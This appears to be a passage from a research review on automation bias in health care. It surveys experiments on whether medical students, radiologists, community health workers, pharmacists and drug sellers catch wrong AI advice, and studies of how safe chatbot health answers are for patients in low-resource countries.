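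Medical students also remained open to bad AI advice after a single lecture on what AI can and cannot do. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students attended such a lecture, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The new ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether it had made their rankings more accurate.

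### Does expertise protect?

An older experiment with mammograms, which Sánchez describes, suggests that expertise gives partial protection against wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

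When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group seemed to lose no accuracy with correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones far better than the others, but still followed them with an incorrect rating more than half the time.

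Experts can also make mistakes when the AI fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but the same thing could happen when a clinical officer in Nairobi sees a green tick beside a wrong treatment.

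Community health workers have far less medical training than radiologists, but they may know a few subjects very well. A worker who has advised parents on childhood vaccines for 15 years may spot a wrong vaccination date, even if she could not catch an error about heart disease. How well she protects patients depends on whether the AI's mistakes fall within the work she knows.

### How community health workers picture the AI

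India's ASHAs, who receive only a few weeks of training, often assume that an AI is a reliable measuring device. For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh by telephone in 2020. Each first watched a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone camera and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The script included a line saying that the app works most of the time but sometimes makes mistakes.

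Despite that warning, 17 of the 21 said they would trust the app. Six said they would trust it over their own diagnosis if the two disagreed. Fifteen felt sure they would know when the app was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss an error. Twelve said they would deal with a suspected misdiagnosis by checking again, which usually meant repeating the scan until the result matched what they believed.

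Repeating the scan doesn't help with errors the worker doesn't suspect. If the app wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and the ASHA agrees, she has no reason to try again. She may also repeat the scan when the app is right and she disagrees, until it gives a wrong result.

The interviews are weak evidence about warnings in general. The warning was one line in a video about an imaginary app, which is easy to overlook, and no comparison group watched the video without it. The ASHAs were also predicting their own behaviour with a technology they had never used at work.

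In a later study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) asked 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh to photograph a yellow-tinted baby doll with a mock-up app that appeared to diagnose jaundice but showed a preset result. One worker said that "a machine can never be wrong", and others compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor. When the display conflicted with what workers knew about jaundice, they began to doubt their own knowledge.

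Comparing an LLM to a thermometer is understandable but misleading. A thermometer does one simple job, and a worker can check a strange reading by touching the child's forehead. An LLM may identify the right illness but recommend the wrong dose in the same reply, so a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the dose is correct.

To explain its diagnosis, the app also showed pictures highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced it most. All the workers struggled to understand them. Many thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice, although jaundice affects the whole body. The pictures still increased their trust in the app. An explanation that workers misread can therefore make a wrong diagnosis more convincing without making the error easier to detect.

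Workers may also rely on a tool for things it was not designed to do. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) showed 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning. Several wanted to ask it for clinical information or play its audio to families. A chatbot that plays a hesitant patient convincingly may still give poor medical advice, and testing it as a training aid would not reveal that problem.

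### The same advice in four voices

Whether people follow advice can depend more on who seems to be giving it than on whether it is right. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had never used an LLM chatbot. Each ASHA saw four screenshots of a WhatsApp exchange, one at a time, and said whether she would follow the chatbot's advice. About half of the advice was wrong.

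The researchers wrote each piece of advice in four ways. One version stated it plainly, one gave the percentage of local ASHAs who followed it, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one cited health department guidelines. Some questions had clear answers, such as when to give a vaccine. In others, the official answer conflicted with what families would accept. For example, when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family refuses, the answer in the training materials is to keep counselling them.

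The table shows how often ASHAs said they would follow the advice. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Wadhwa and colleagues report.

| Voice of the chatbot | Clear question, right advice | Clear question, wrong advice | Unclear question, right advice | Unclear question, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 15 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
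| Story about a fellow ASHA | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Health department | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 14 |

Across all four voices, the ASHAs accepted 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a selectivity of 25 percentage points. But they accepted 34 of the 36 wrong answers that came as a story about a colleague, and only two of the 25 that came from the health department.

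The workers also liked the storytelling chatbot best. It won 53 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons, while the official one won 11. A developer who chose the chatbot workers preferred would have chosen the one whose mistakes they were most likely to follow.

In interviews, ASHAs described the story as reassurance from someone who knew villages like theirs. One accepted the false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not receive it later. She had never heard this before, but she believed it because the chatbot attributed it to an ASHA from her own health centre, and she thought it might be an update she had not been taught. The official tone made another worker more cautious, and she said she "slowed down and compared" the advice with what she already knew.

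Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that formality encourages reflection, but a simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the two wrong versions made different claims. In the story about the reluctant family, an ASHA had stopped counselling them, which could well be true, and a listener might sympathise with her decision. The official version claimed that, under health department guidelines, ASHAs should not insist, which contradicted their training. If workers rejected the official version because they knew the guidelines, official wording would give less protection on subjects they had never studied.

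The experiment was also small and brief. Each figure in the table is based on 11 to 21 answers, and nobody used the advice to treat a patient. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the official voice might lose its effect once workers got used to it.

### Why wrong advice gets through

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. *Black Box Warning* describes how people tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, a habit researchers studied in aviation before medicine. Sánchez suggests this may be a particular problem with LLMs because checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the advice saves little work unless the clinician trusts it. A radiologist, by contrast, can quickly look again at a spot that software has marked on an image. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the trials did not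 test it.

Fluent wording may also discourage checking, but there is little evidence for this. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warning to opinion and survey papers, in which the concern is greatest for inexperienced learners. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. The experiment with four voices comes closest. It shows that wording can change what people accept, but it varied the apparent source of the advice, not its fluency.

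There is better evidence that people accept wrong advice because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. Inexperienced radiologists were misled more often than experienced ones, and some ASHAs treated an unfamiliar claim as new information. In Hayden and colleagues' exercise, the students who had done worst without the AI gained the most from it, but people who need help with a diagnosis usually also find it hard to tell when that help is wrong.

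People can accept wrong AI advice without believing that machines are infallible. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Teaching health workers that AI makes mistakes may therefore address only part of the problem.

In the Rajasthan experiment, an official-sounding chatbot made wrong advice easier for ASHAs to reject. Rank may do more harm by stopping workers from asking a person than by making them obey a chatbot. One ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues that a supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. She stopped asking about her mistakes after that, and she liked the friendly chatbot because it would not judge her. A worker in her position might use a chatbot instead of asking a supervisor who could have corrected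 its advice.

Time pressure is a plausible reason people accept wrong advice, but none of these experiments varied the time available. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the median consultation in the Nairobi trial, with no patient to examine and no queue. They still made mistakes, so wrong advice can mislead people even without the pressures of a clinic, but the experiment did not measure how much worse those pressures make the problem.

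Finally, a long run of good advice gives people a reason to stop checking. The mammography experiment started with ten correct suggestions to encourage this, but it had no comparison group that started with mistakes. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order in which doctors saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order made no difference to how readily they accepted later ones. This is evidence against people becoming complacent within minutes, but they could still become complacent over months of reliable advice.

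### Good advice that goes unused

Doctors also lose accuracy when they ignore correct AI advice. In the Pakistani trial that compared doctors with and without an LLM, the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for the doctors who had access to it. Written cases favour the model because someone has already collected and organised the facts, but the doctors were given the same facts.

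Goh and colleagues proposed, but did not test, several explanations, including poor prompts and doctors' tendency to dismiss suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" found that people distrust and override algorithms even when told the algorithm is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, so the doctors best able to catch an AI's errors may also be the most likely to reject its good advice.

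Poorly fitting suggestions can make this worse. Sánchez describes a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed the real cases. A community health worker could likewise learn to dismiss a chatbot's advice if it keeps recommending drugs her clinic does not stock.

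Medically correct advice can also seem impossible to carry out. One ASHA in the Rajasthan study said that some families resist hospital births so aggressively that she cannot keep pressing them. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that chatbots acknowledge such obstacles and suggest a workable next step, such as a follow-up visit.

They consider wrongly accepting advice a more serious error than wrongly rejecting it. They argue that a worker who rejects good advice falls back on her training, her supervisor and her colleagues, so the patient gets the usual care. This argument is reasonable where the usual care is good, but weaker in clinics like those in Kano, where doctors found fault with most of the workers' original plans, or where the worker has nobody to call.

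A general warning that made a health worker follow less AI advice would lead her to reject good advice along with bad. To improve her judgement, a warning has to help her identify which recommendation is doubtful. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that chatbots indicate when a particular answer is uncertain, but their experiment did not test this. Such warnings would work only if the AI's confidence were lower when its answers were wrong.

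### How far do test cases carry over to clinics?

Errors were much more common in these experiments than in the clinics where researchers have measured them. In the Pakistani trial, half of the suggestions given to one group were wrong. About half of the advice to the ASHAs was also wrong, and so were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. In Nairobi, by contrast, reviewers found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the AI's long replies and considered about 4% of the red alerts unsafe.

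The experiments could underestimate or overestimate how often people accept wrong advice in practice. Because the error rate in the experiments is high, participants who notice one mistake may become suspicious of the next suggestion, and they would be easier to mislead in a clinic where mistakes are rare. But participants also know that a mistake on a written case cannot hurt anyone, and they may take more care with a real patient whom they can examine again.

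Even if people are just as easy to mislead in a clinic, the average effect will be much smaller. If the flawed cases explain the whole 14-point drop in the Pakistani doctors' average score, the doctors lost about 28 points on each flawed case. With errors in 8% of cases instead of 50%, their average score would fall by about 2 points. Similar doctors gained 27.5 points from having an LLM, so access could still be worthwhile unless the few errors were especially dangerous.

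The errors planted in experiments may also differ from those AI makes on its own. Researchers usually insert a mistake into advice on a case with a known answer and see whether people accept it. Such experiments are a poor guide to how often health workers would notice that AI advice had left something out or endorsed their own mistake. These two kinds of error accounted for most of the major safety concerns in Nairobi. Most randomised studies also use written cases or other structured tasks, as Cusacovich and colleagues note, so they leave out the conversation in which a clinician decides what to ask.

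Evidence from live care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked for signs that doctors were adopting an LLM's assessments uncritically. A computer analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the LLM's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors were not simply copying the LLM, but the analysis did not examine wrong assessments separately, and doctors who ignored good advice would also have written notes similar to those of doctors without the LLM.

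*Black Box Warning* cites a study that shows clearer harm from an older technology, computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

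## Do pharmacists and drug sellers stop harmful recommendations?

Pharmacists and drug sellers probably catch some kinds of harmful AI advice but welcome other kinds, because their income depends on what customers buy. No published trial in Africa or Asia appears to have measured whether pharmacy staff catch an AI's errors. The closest evidence comes from studies in which actors posed as customers, trials of malaria tests in drug shops, and experiments with American pharmacists.

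Many people with a fever go to a shop before a clinic. *A cluster-randomized trial of client and provider-directed financial interventions to align incentives* (Laktabai, Kimachas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that patients in about a third of the world's 247 million or more yearly malaria cases seek care at chemists, pharmacies and drug shops. *A cluster-randomized trial of client and provider directed financial interventions* (Visser, Laktabai and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 60% of feverish children in Nigeria go to a medicine retailer first. The person at the counter often chooses the treatment for these customers, and is the last one who can stop a wrong drug or dose when a customer brings a prescription.

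Customers may not know whether a qualified pharmacist or an untrained attendant is serving them. *What roles do accredited drug dispensing outlets in Tanzania play* (Chalker, Vialle-Valentin and colleagues, 2015) describes shops whose dispensers rank between the two. They receive training and may legally sell selected antibiotics and similar drugs. Most pharmacy studies record what the shop did regardless of who was serving, so they can't show how much a pharmacist's training helps.

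### What sellers do without AI

Researchers often study pharmacies by sending standardised patients, trained actors who present the same case at every shop. Satyanarayana, Kwan and colleagues (2016), in *Use of standardised patients to assess antibiotic dispensing for tuberculosis by pharmacies*, sent them to 622 pharmacies in Delhi, Mumbai and Patna. In one case, the actor reported two to three weeks of cough and fever, which could be tuberculosis. In the other, the actor reported a month of illness and brought a laboratory report confirming tuberculosis, but said they didn't fully understand it. The correct response to both was to refer the customer to a health-care provider without selling antibiotics or steroids, which legally required a prescription.

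| | Symptoms only (599 visits) | Positive test report (601 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred the customer | 16% | 67% |
| Managed the case correctly | 13% | 62% |
| Supplied an antibiotic | 37% | 16% |
| Average number of medicines supplied | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Some of the drugs could have done harm. One pharmacy in ten supplied a fluoroquinolone, a type of antibiotic that can temporarily relieve tuberculosis symptoms and so delay diagnosis.

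The test report made a large difference, almost entirely because it led sellers to refer more customers. A seller who understood the report could have sold antibiotics to a customer who didn't understand it, but most sellers did not do this. An AI that recognised possible tuberculosis from a long cough might therefore prompt more referrals. Its effect would probably be smaller than the report's, because it could only raise a suspicion and the customer would have no document to support it.

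Sellers who mishandled the case without a report may not have recognised the illness, or they may have suspected it and sold medicine anyway. AI advice can help with the first problem but does much less for a seller who already knows what to do. Child diarrhoea is a clear example of the second problem. The standard treatment is oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that the parent mixes with water. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that most health-care providers in developing countries know the salts save lives, yet few prescribe them. LAist's *There's a cheap and effective way to treat childhood diarrhea* describes an Indian household survey in which pharmacies had recommended the salts to only 17% of 400 patients.

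### Is it profit or what the customer wants?

Indian providers may sell antibiotics instead of rehydration salts for diarrhoea because antibiotics earn nearly twice as much profit, or because providers believe customers prefer them. Wagner and colleagues separated these explanations in a randomised trial with more than 2,000 private providers, including clinics and pharmacies, in Karnataka and Bihar. Actors posed as parents of a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for the salts, some for antibiotics, and some left the choice to the provider.

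A fourth group also let the provider choose the treatment, but the provider would not profit from the choice. According to the trial's registration, *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), this group were scripted to say that they could get drugs free from an uncle who owned a drug shop but knew little about treatment, so they only wanted a professional's recommendation.

The share of providers who prescribed or supplied the salts rose from 28% when the actors expressed no preference to 55% when they asked for the salts. Removing the profit made no difference on average, but at pharmacies it raised the share who recommended the salts by 9 percentage points. Providers guessed that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, although households reported preferring them to any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misunderstanding explains 42% of the failure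 to prescribe the salts, while financial incentives explain 5%.

The 5% is an average over all providers and probably understates the role of profit in pharmacies. But even in pharmacies, many sellers failed to recommend the salts when they had nothing to gain from an alternative. A seller may therefore ignore correct advice from an AI to please the customer or to earn more.

### When the advice is not to buy

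A rapid malaria test is a useful stand-in for AI advice because its result gives the seller a reason to sell a malaria drug or withhold it. Laktabai and colleagues introduced cheap tests in 39 medicine shops in western Kenya, and Visser and colleagues did the same in 48 shops in Lagos. The table shows how many customers with malaria symptoms bought an artemisinin combination, the recommended type of malaria drug.

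| | Kenya | Lagos |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 1,666 of 2,220 (75%) | 960 of 1,663 (58%) |
| Tested negative at the shop | 393 of 1,554 (25%) | 99 of 375 (26%) |
| Tested positive at the shop | 612 of 842 (73%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

Customers who chose a test may already have been more willing to leave without the drug, and both they and the seller influenced whether they bought it. Still, negative results probably prevented many unnecessary sales. In a Ugandan trial, *A Cluster Randomised Trial Introducing Rapid Diagnostic Tests into Registered Drug Shops*, only 1.5% of patients who tested negative received the recommended malaria treatment. Sellers can evidently follow advice even when it means losing a sale.

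Sellers who withhold a malaria drug may sell something else instead. *Introducing rapid tests for malaria into the retail sector*, a companion study to a Ugandan drug-shop trial, found that about 38% of customers with a negative test bought an antibiotic, compared with 15% of those who were not tested. In Lagos, the pattern was the opposite, and 18% of customers bought an antibiotic after a negative test, compared with 29% of those who were not tested. In Kenya, customers who tested negative spent almost twice as much in total as untested customers, although they may have had more money to begin with. If an AI advised against a malaria drug and the seller supplied an unnecessary antibiotic, a study that tracked only the malaria drug would record that good advice had been followed.

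The customer also knew the test result and had usually paid for the test, so a seller who ignored a negative result risked an argument. With a worker-facing AI, only the seller sees the advice against a drug, so the customer has no reason to object to buying it.

Sellers did not always pass on benefits meant for customers. In some of the Kenyan and Lagos shops, owners had agreed to give the malaria drug free to anyone who tested positive, and the researchers reimbursed them. Only 21% of eligible customers in Kenya reported getting it free, and in Lagos, none of the customers who remembered the price said they got it free. Laktabai and colleagues suggest that some owners may have kept the money, but more than half of the Kenyan customers who tested positive did not know what they had paid for the drug. The reimbursements also arrived days after the sale, which may have weakened the link between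 the two.

Payments can work under other conditions. *Designing Incentive Contracts to Improve the Diagnosis and Treatment of Malaria* (Dieci, Gertler and Kolstad, 2024) tested patient subsidies and payments to pharmacists in Kenya. Both increased malaria testing, by an average of 25 percentage points, and more customers received appropriate treatment.

Sellers and customers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a recovery. In *Testing for malaria does not cure any pain*, a Ugandan woman described testing negative but receiving a malaria drug because she looked so ill. She got better and concluded that the test had been wrong, though she might have recovered without the drug. A seller who overrides correct AI advice could similarly become more confident in their own judgment if the customer recovers.

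### Which AI errors would a seller catch?

These findings suggest that a seller's response to an AI error depends on whether the error helps or hurts sales. Nobody has tested the table's predictions with an AI in a shop.

| AI error | Effect on the seller | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic for a viral cough | Gains a sale | Accepts it, especially if the customer wants an antibiotic |
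| Fails to recommend referral for possible tuberculosis | Keeps a customer | Accepts it, since few sellers refer without a test result |
| Tells a customer with malaria to buy nothing | Loses a sale | Often rejects it, correctly |
| Recommends a drug the shop doesn't stock | Loses a sale | Notices, but may substitute an unsuitable drug |
| Gives the wrong dose of a suitable drug | Little change | A pharmacist may catch it, but an untrained attendant may not |

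The same seller can therefore seem good at stopping harmful recommendations from one AI and bad at stopping those from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller follows 90% of recommendations to sell a drug and 50% of recommendations not to, without judging whether they are right. The AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them harmful, and half of the customers need a drug.

If 80 of the harmful recommendations are to sell an unnecessary drug and 20 are to withhold a necessary one, the seller follows 82 of the 100. The seller also follows 642 of the 900 helpful recommendations, or 71%, so selectivity is −11 percentage points. If 80 of the harmful recommendations are instead to withhold a necessary drug and 20 are to sell an unnecessary one, the seller follows 58 of the 100 and 69% of the helpful ones. Selectivity is then +11 points, although the seller's behaviour has not changed.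 A pharmacy trial that used an overcautious AI could therefore make sellers look like a safeguard, even though the same sellers would pass on the errors of an AI that recommended too many drugs.

Real sellers also use some judgement, as the Indian pharmacies did when they saw a positive tuberculosis test. But when an AI's error is profitable, the sales incentive adds to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. That incentive could also make sellers less likely to question an AI that a drug company had influenced.

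### Pharmacists checking pills with an unreliable AI

The clearest experiment on whether pharmacists catch AI errors was run online in the United States, without customers or sales. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a picture of the correct medicine. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that advised accepting or rejecting them. For half of the pharmacists, the AI also displayed its level of certainty.

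The researchers chose images that led the AI to misidentify 21 of the 100 pills, compared with fewer than two in 100 normally. In three of the 21 cases, it still correctly advised rejecting the bottle, so its advice was wrong 18 times.

| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | AI without certainty shown | AI with certainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI advised accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
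| Wrong pills, AI advised rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI advised rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI advised accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The figures without AI come from a separate set of images, and each applies to all right pills or all wrong pills.

The error in the last row is the most dangerous because the patient would go home with the wrong medicine. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's certainty protected against it. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and 25 of 30 decisions were correct with one version of the AI compared with 23 of 30 with the other, a difference too small to support the conclusion. Pharmacists who saw the AI's certainty also rejected more of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, so the display may have made them more cautious in general.

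Across all cases, the pharmacists followed about 95 to 97% of the right advice and 14 to 19% of the wrong advice. This selectivity of around 80 points is far above the 18 points for red alerts in Nairobi and the 4 points in Kano. Some of this agreement reflects decisions the pharmacists would have made without the advice. The task also made errors unusually easy to find because the correct pill was on the screen, whereas a drug seller deciding whether a child's cough needs an antibiotic has no such picture to compare.

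*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, measured how much 50 American pharmacists trusted a pill-recognition AI. The AI either showed its advice from the start or intervened only when it disagreed with them. When it wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell most among pharmacists whose correct decision it had just challenged. Such false alarms might lead a pharmacist to dismiss a later, correct warning, but the trust ratings cannot show whether that happened.

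Checking a prescription takes more medical knowledge than matching pills to it, and the pharmacist may know less than the AI. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that leading LLMs outperformed pharmacists on a range of prescription-review tasks, especially at recognising errors. A pharmacist could still catch mistakes about the customer or the local stock. But if trained pharmacists recognise fewer prescribing errors than an LLM, an untrained attendant is unlikely to catch many of the LLM's own errors.

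### The study that is missing

Most recent work on AI in pharmacies does not examine whether pharmacists and drug sellers stop harmful recommendations. *Integrating Large Language Models Into UAE Community Pharmacies* surveyed pharmacists in the United Arab Emirates and found that most were willing to use LLMs. Microsoft describes an app that helps small Kenyan pharmacies lose less money on expired medicines. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* had hospital pharmacists review written cases with and without an LLM's output. This is closer to the question, but it does not cover interactions with customers or sales.

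Researchers could directly test whether sellers stop harmful recommendations by sending standardised patients, actors who present scripted cases, to shops that already use an AI adviser. The software would identify each scripted case by a detail such as an invented name, and randomly give the seller right or wrong advice. Some of the wrong advice would recommend an unnecessary drug, and some would omit a necessary one. Because the actors would not take the medicine, researchers could introduce errors without endangering a patient. They would have to correct each error with the staff soon after the visit, before anyone repeated it to a real customer.

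The actors could also use the script about the uncle's drug shop in half of the visits. If sellers rejected more of the unnecessary drugs when they had nothing to sell, profit would be part of the reason they normally accept them. *The Role of Retail Providers in Antimicrobial Resistance* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a study without AI at 200 pharmacies and clinics in Kenya that already varies what actors request and how much they care about price.

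Abaluck and colleagues had workers write a plan before seeing the advice, but doing this at a shop counter would be unnatural and might make sellers more careful. Researchers could measure the AI's effect by sending actors with the same case to a random group of shops with the AI switched off. The actors should record whether a pharmacist or an attendant served them and keep whatever they bought, so that the results do not depend on the seller's account. A questionnaire weeks later could then test whether the staff knew the right treatment. *Antimicrobial Use and Management of Childhood Diarrhea at Community Drug Retail Outlets* (2022) did this in Ethiopia by matching questionnaires with simulated patients.

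Such a study would be large but feasible, since the diarrhoea trial in India included 2,282 visits. The advice could be right or wrong, it could be to sell or not to sell, and the seller could stand to profit or not, which makes eight combinations. About 95 visits for each, or roughly 760 in all, would usually be enough to detect a difference between follow rates of 50% and 70%. The study would need more visits if it returned to the same shops, included a comparison group without AI, or reported results separately for pharmacists and attendants.

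## Are patients safer with a health worker in between than with a chatbot alone?

No published trial in a low-resource setting appears to have compared patients who consult a chatbot alone with patients whose health worker consults one. Separate studies suggest that a health worker may help more by describing the illness properly to the AI, which patients often fail to do, than by catching its mistakes.

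The comparison should also include care without AI, which studies in Kano and in Indian pharmacies found is often poor. Even a chatbot that makes mistakes could improve on that care. But the randomised trial in Nairobi did not detect an effect on treatment failure, so giving health workers an AI does not guarantee better results for patients.

### Patients who ask the AI themselves

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three LLMs, and the rest used any source they liked. People with an LLM identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than people without one. When given the same scenarios directly, the LLMs identified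 a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%.

The models outperformed their users by about 60 percentage points at naming the condition, but by only about 12 at choosing what to do. The choice of action matters more for safety, because a patient who gets to hospital in time does not need to know the name of the illness. On their own, the models chose the wrong action in more than four cases in ten, so better communication would have solved only part of the problem.

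According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The participants were in the UK, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. The participants had the relevant facts in front of them, whereas a real patient first has to realise which facts are relevant.

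Newer models still tend to give advice before they have asked enough questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted cases. In one, a patient who was vomiting suspected food poisoning. Later messages showed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing strangely, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. In their first replies, all three models gave home-care advice and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines.

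Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. No first reply did this when Hua and colleagues added a general instruction to ask questions first, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines straight away. The models were much better at responding to dangers the patient mentioned. Without the instruction, they corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep or drinking alcohol, 8 of 9 times. The experiment shows how a consultation can fail, but it can't show how often this happens because it used only four cases, each run once per model and condition.

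A community health worker who has visited a family for years may already know that a patient has diabetes and can include it in her question to the chatbot. She can also check a relative's account against what she sees. In the test of ChatGPT Health described by Hua and colleagues, the product's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family in the written case played down the symptoms. The product also under-triaged 52% of emergencies in that test, but this figure may not apply to ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on the format of the test.

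### Real conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied what people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had asked ChatGPT. They paid 1,252 users, recruited through a crowdwork platform, to share their full chat histories, covering December 2022 to February 2026. The histories contained 15,555 conversations about health, from 754 of the users.

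Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored ChatGPT's answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The scores reflected how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included safeguards such as advice to see a doctor. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or lower as high-risk. They then rescored 5,657 of the conversations after giving Gemini the health information that the user had revealed in earlier chats.

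| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, all health conversations | 21.5% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Users with at least one high-risk conversation | 58.3% | 51.6% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| High-risk, rescored conversations, without user's history | 29.3% | 38.3% | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| High-risk, same conversations, with user's history | 44.4% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 51.1% |

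High-risk conversations were most common where people were most likely to act on the answer. They made up 33% to 40% of conversations about symptoms and 40% to 48% of those about a particular condition and its care, but 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. About 48% contained incorrect or directly harmful advice. In 44%, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. Unsafe treatments and unsafe diagnoses each occurred in a quarter of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease.

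Men and women received high-risk answers about equally often in three of the countries, but in Nigeria the rate was 27.7% for women and 10.0% for men. Nigerian women also asked about a dependant more often (in 11% of their health conversations, compared with 1% of men's), but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap in high-risk answers.

Advice that is safe for most people can endanger a particular user. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but may seriously harm someone with an ulcer. Gemini rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as high-risk once it had the user's history. This is partly because the scoring rules allowed it to deduct a point for vulnerable users, but roughly one conversation in seven or eight lost at least three points. A community health worker may be able to catch this kind of error because she knows her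 neighbours' medical histories, while a drug seller serving a stranger probably cannot.

The overall rate of about one in five is uncertain. It may be too low, because other AI judges have been too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three AI judges each passed between 10 and 16 of the 23 answers that a human panel considered inappropriate. AI judges in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) were little better than chance at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones. On the other hand, long conversations had more chances to include a bad answer, which could have raised the rate. The users were also digitally literate crowdworkers, four fifths of them under 36, and nobody checked whether any of them came to harm.

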